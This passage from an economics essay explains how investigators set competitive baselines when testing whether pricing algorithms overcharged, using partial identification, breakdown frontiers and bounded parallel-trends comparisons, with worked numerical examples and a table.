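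Hermstrüwer and Imhof, writing in ProMarket, describe how a baseline taken from one market can fail in another. Japanese procurement rules set upper and lower limits on bids, which pushes honest bids close together. Closely spaced bids are a sign of collusion elsewhere, so models trained on data from other countries produce many false positives in Japan. In Brazil, bids for oil infrastructure vary widely even under competition, and models trained on road construction miss the cartels.

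Too many flags can make a screen hard to use. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) reports that South Korea's automated system gave so many tenders high scores that officials struggled to choose which to investigate. They had improved it by 2018, and 13 of the 16 cases in which they used it between 2007 and 2021 date from 2018 or later.

### Reporting a range

An investigator can be open about the baseline by reporting every verdict that the admissible baselines support. This follows partial identification, an approach that the econometrician Charles Manski pioneered. The investigator keeps only the credible assumptions and reports all the values consistent with them and the data, instead of adding assumptions until the data yield a single number.

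Suppose the evidence in the example shows that the unit cost is 1 and that independent learners would have charged between 1.473 and 1.60. The overcharge is then between 6.3 and 15.4 percent, and Δ is between 0.49 and 0.71. The firms overcharged under every admissible baseline, but the choice of baseline could more than double the damages.

If the cost could also be as high as 1.10, the static Nash price could be 1.563. Independent learners who exceeded it by the same 0.127 as before would charge 1.69, and the overcharge could be as low as 0.6 percent. The two uncertainties together almost overturn the finding, though neither comes close alone, so an expert who varies one assumption at a time would miss this.

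### How wrong would the baseline have to be?

Breakdown analysis starts with a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that still support it, as Masten and Poirier (2017) do in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. When only one assumption is in doubt, the result is a single number called a breakdown point, which Joel Horowitz and Manski introduced in 1995. In the example, the finding of an overcharge no longer holds if the true baseline is 0.227 higher than the static Nash price, or if the true cost is 26 percent above the assumed one.

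Miller and Weinberg would have needed a 13 percent cost increase to explain Anheuser-Busch's prices without coordination. That figure is also a breakdown point, although they do not call it one. By contrast, Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate that coordination raised rents by 1.4 percent would fall to about zero if their estimate of non-collusive rents were only about 1.4 percent too low.

When two assumptions are in doubt, the breakdown point becomes a curve called the breakdown frontier. The table shows this curve for the two firms charging 1.70. Each entry is how far above the static Nash price independent learners could charge before the conclusion fails.

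| True unit cost | Some overcharge | Overcharge of at least 5% | Overcharge of at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.227 | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| 1.10 | 0.137 | 0.056 | Fails |
| 1.20 | 0.050 | Fails | Fails |
| 1.258 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

If learners would have charged 0.127 above the static Nash price without coordinating, a cost error of 11 percent is enough to overturn the finding of collusion, compared with 26 percent when the baseline is the static Nash price itself. Errors larger than these thresholds make the evidence inconclusive, but they don't show that the firms competed.

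Conclusions further to the right in the table are stronger, and fewer combinations of assumptions support them. Masten and Poirier found the same pattern in data on former child soldiers in Uganda. Their original estimates assumed that soldiering was as good as random and that it did not change anyone's rank in the wage distribution. Sufficiently weak conclusions about its effect on wages still held when both assumptions failed to some degree. Some stronger conclusions held when ranks changed, but not necessarily when recruitment was non-random.

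Data can also rule out baselines that are too low. Suppose the same two programs charge 1.52 in a second market with identical costs and demand, where they have no way to coordinate. If cost is 1, that price is 0.047 above the static Nash price, so an investigator can no longer assume that independent learners stay within 0.02 of it. Assuming that they exceed it by at most 0.10 is consistent with the second market and still implies an overcharge in the first. Masten and Poirier's *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) describes such a range of assumptions, weak enough that the data don't refute them and strong enough to support the conclusion. If the programs had charged 1.70 in the second market too, no assumption would meet both conditions.

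### Bounds from a comparison market

A baseline taken from a comparison market relies on a doubtful assumption, called parallel trends, that prices in both markets would have changed by the same amount without collusion. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) replaces this assumption with a limit on how far the trends could have diverged. It builds on a study of American gun laws by Manski and John Pepper.

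Suppose the two firms charged 1.50 just before the suspected collusion, while sellers in a comparison market charged 1.46. One period later the firms charge 1.70 and the other sellers 1.50. Under parallel trends, the firms would have raised their price by 0.04 to 1.54, so the overcharge is 0.16. But the gap between the two markets had moved before, by as much as 0.06 from one period to the next. If it could have moved by up to M̄ times that amount without collusion, then

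overcharge = 0.16 ± M̄ × 0.06

Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the change as after it. At that value, the overcharge is between 0.10 and 0.22, and the baseline is between 1.48 and 1.60. The range for the overcharge includes zero only once M̄ reaches about 2.7, which would allow the gap to move almost three times as much as it ever had before the change.

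The limit applies to each period's movement, so the uncertainty grows with each period. If the estimated overcharge stays at 0.16 and M̄ is 1, the range widens to between 0.04 and 0.28 in the second period and includes zero in the third. This makes cartel cases harder, since many cartels last for years.

If the gap had been widening by 0.06 per period, the investigator could instead assume that it would have kept widening at roughly that pace. The trend would then account for 0.06 of the first period's increase, leaving an overcharge of 0.10, plus or minus the amount the pace could have changed.

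Real prices are noisy, so the investigator also has to allow for sampling error. The usual practice is to test whether trends differed beforehand and to assume parallel trends if the test finds no difference. With little data, such a test often misses real differences. The bounds handle scarce data more sensibly because, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains, their confidence intervals tend to be wider when the earlier difference in trends is more uncertain.

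Published breakdown values can be well below the benchmark of 1. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which uses data from Google and Reddit, reports that its estimated effect on daily comments remains statistically significant only up to M̄ = 0.30, and its estimated effect on the number of people commenting only up to M̄ = 0.50.

This method can mislead when agents learn. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that when earlier trends are uninformative, they can be small even though the later divergence is large, which produces narrow bounds around the wrong answer. Suppose managers set prices in both markets and never let the gap move by more than 0.01. The firms under investigation then install pricing programs. With M̄ = 1, the overcharge appears to be between 0.15 and 0.17. But the managers' habits are a poor guide to what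 independent programs would have charged. If those programs would have charged 1.60, the true overcharge is 0.10.

The paper's alternative is a fixed limit that does not depend on earlier trends, but it works only if the researcher sets it high enough. For pricing programs, an investigator could base the limit on reruns of the firms' software with coordination blocked.

### Do wide bounds ever convict anyone?

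If investigators must allow for every baseline that a defendant can propose, they may never find anyone liable. In the screening example, an authority that was unsure of its baseline by 0.04 in either direction might flag only markets that failed against the highest candidate. It would then catch 26 of the 50 colluding markets if the middle candidate was correct. If it was unsure by 0.10, it would catch about 6. Firms would also have a reason to keep poor cost records, because vague records widen the range of possible baselines.

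But some verdicts stay the same under every plausible baseline. If the two firms had charged 1.90 instead of 1.70, the overcharge would be 12 percent even against the baseline of 1.69, which combines a 10 percent cost error with independent learners who overprice. The static Nash price would be 1.90 only if the unit cost were 1.50, and a 50 percent cost error is hard to overlook in a firm's accounts.

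Better evidence can also show an overcharge in a closer case. If invoices show that the unit cost in the original example is at most 1.05, the overcharge at 1.70 is at least 3.3 percent, even if independent learners would have exceeded the static Nash price by 0.127. A lower bound above zero is especially valuable in an American damages claim because it establishes harm.

The law can also decide which side benefits from any remaining doubt. The regret audit of Hartline and colleagues favours the seller when the doubt is about its costs, but not when it is about prices the seller never tried. A similar rule could count missing cost records against a firm that had a duty to keep them, so that the firm would not benefit from being vague about its costs.

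The acceptable level of doubt depends on what the verdict will be used for. Hermstrüwer and Imhof call their models "risk indicators, not verdicts", and the OECD reports that screens rarely provide sufficient proof of a breach. An authority could reasonably request a firm's cost records if the price looks too high against one plausible baseline, but a court deciding whether to fine the firm on price evidence alone should expect the finding to hold against all of them.
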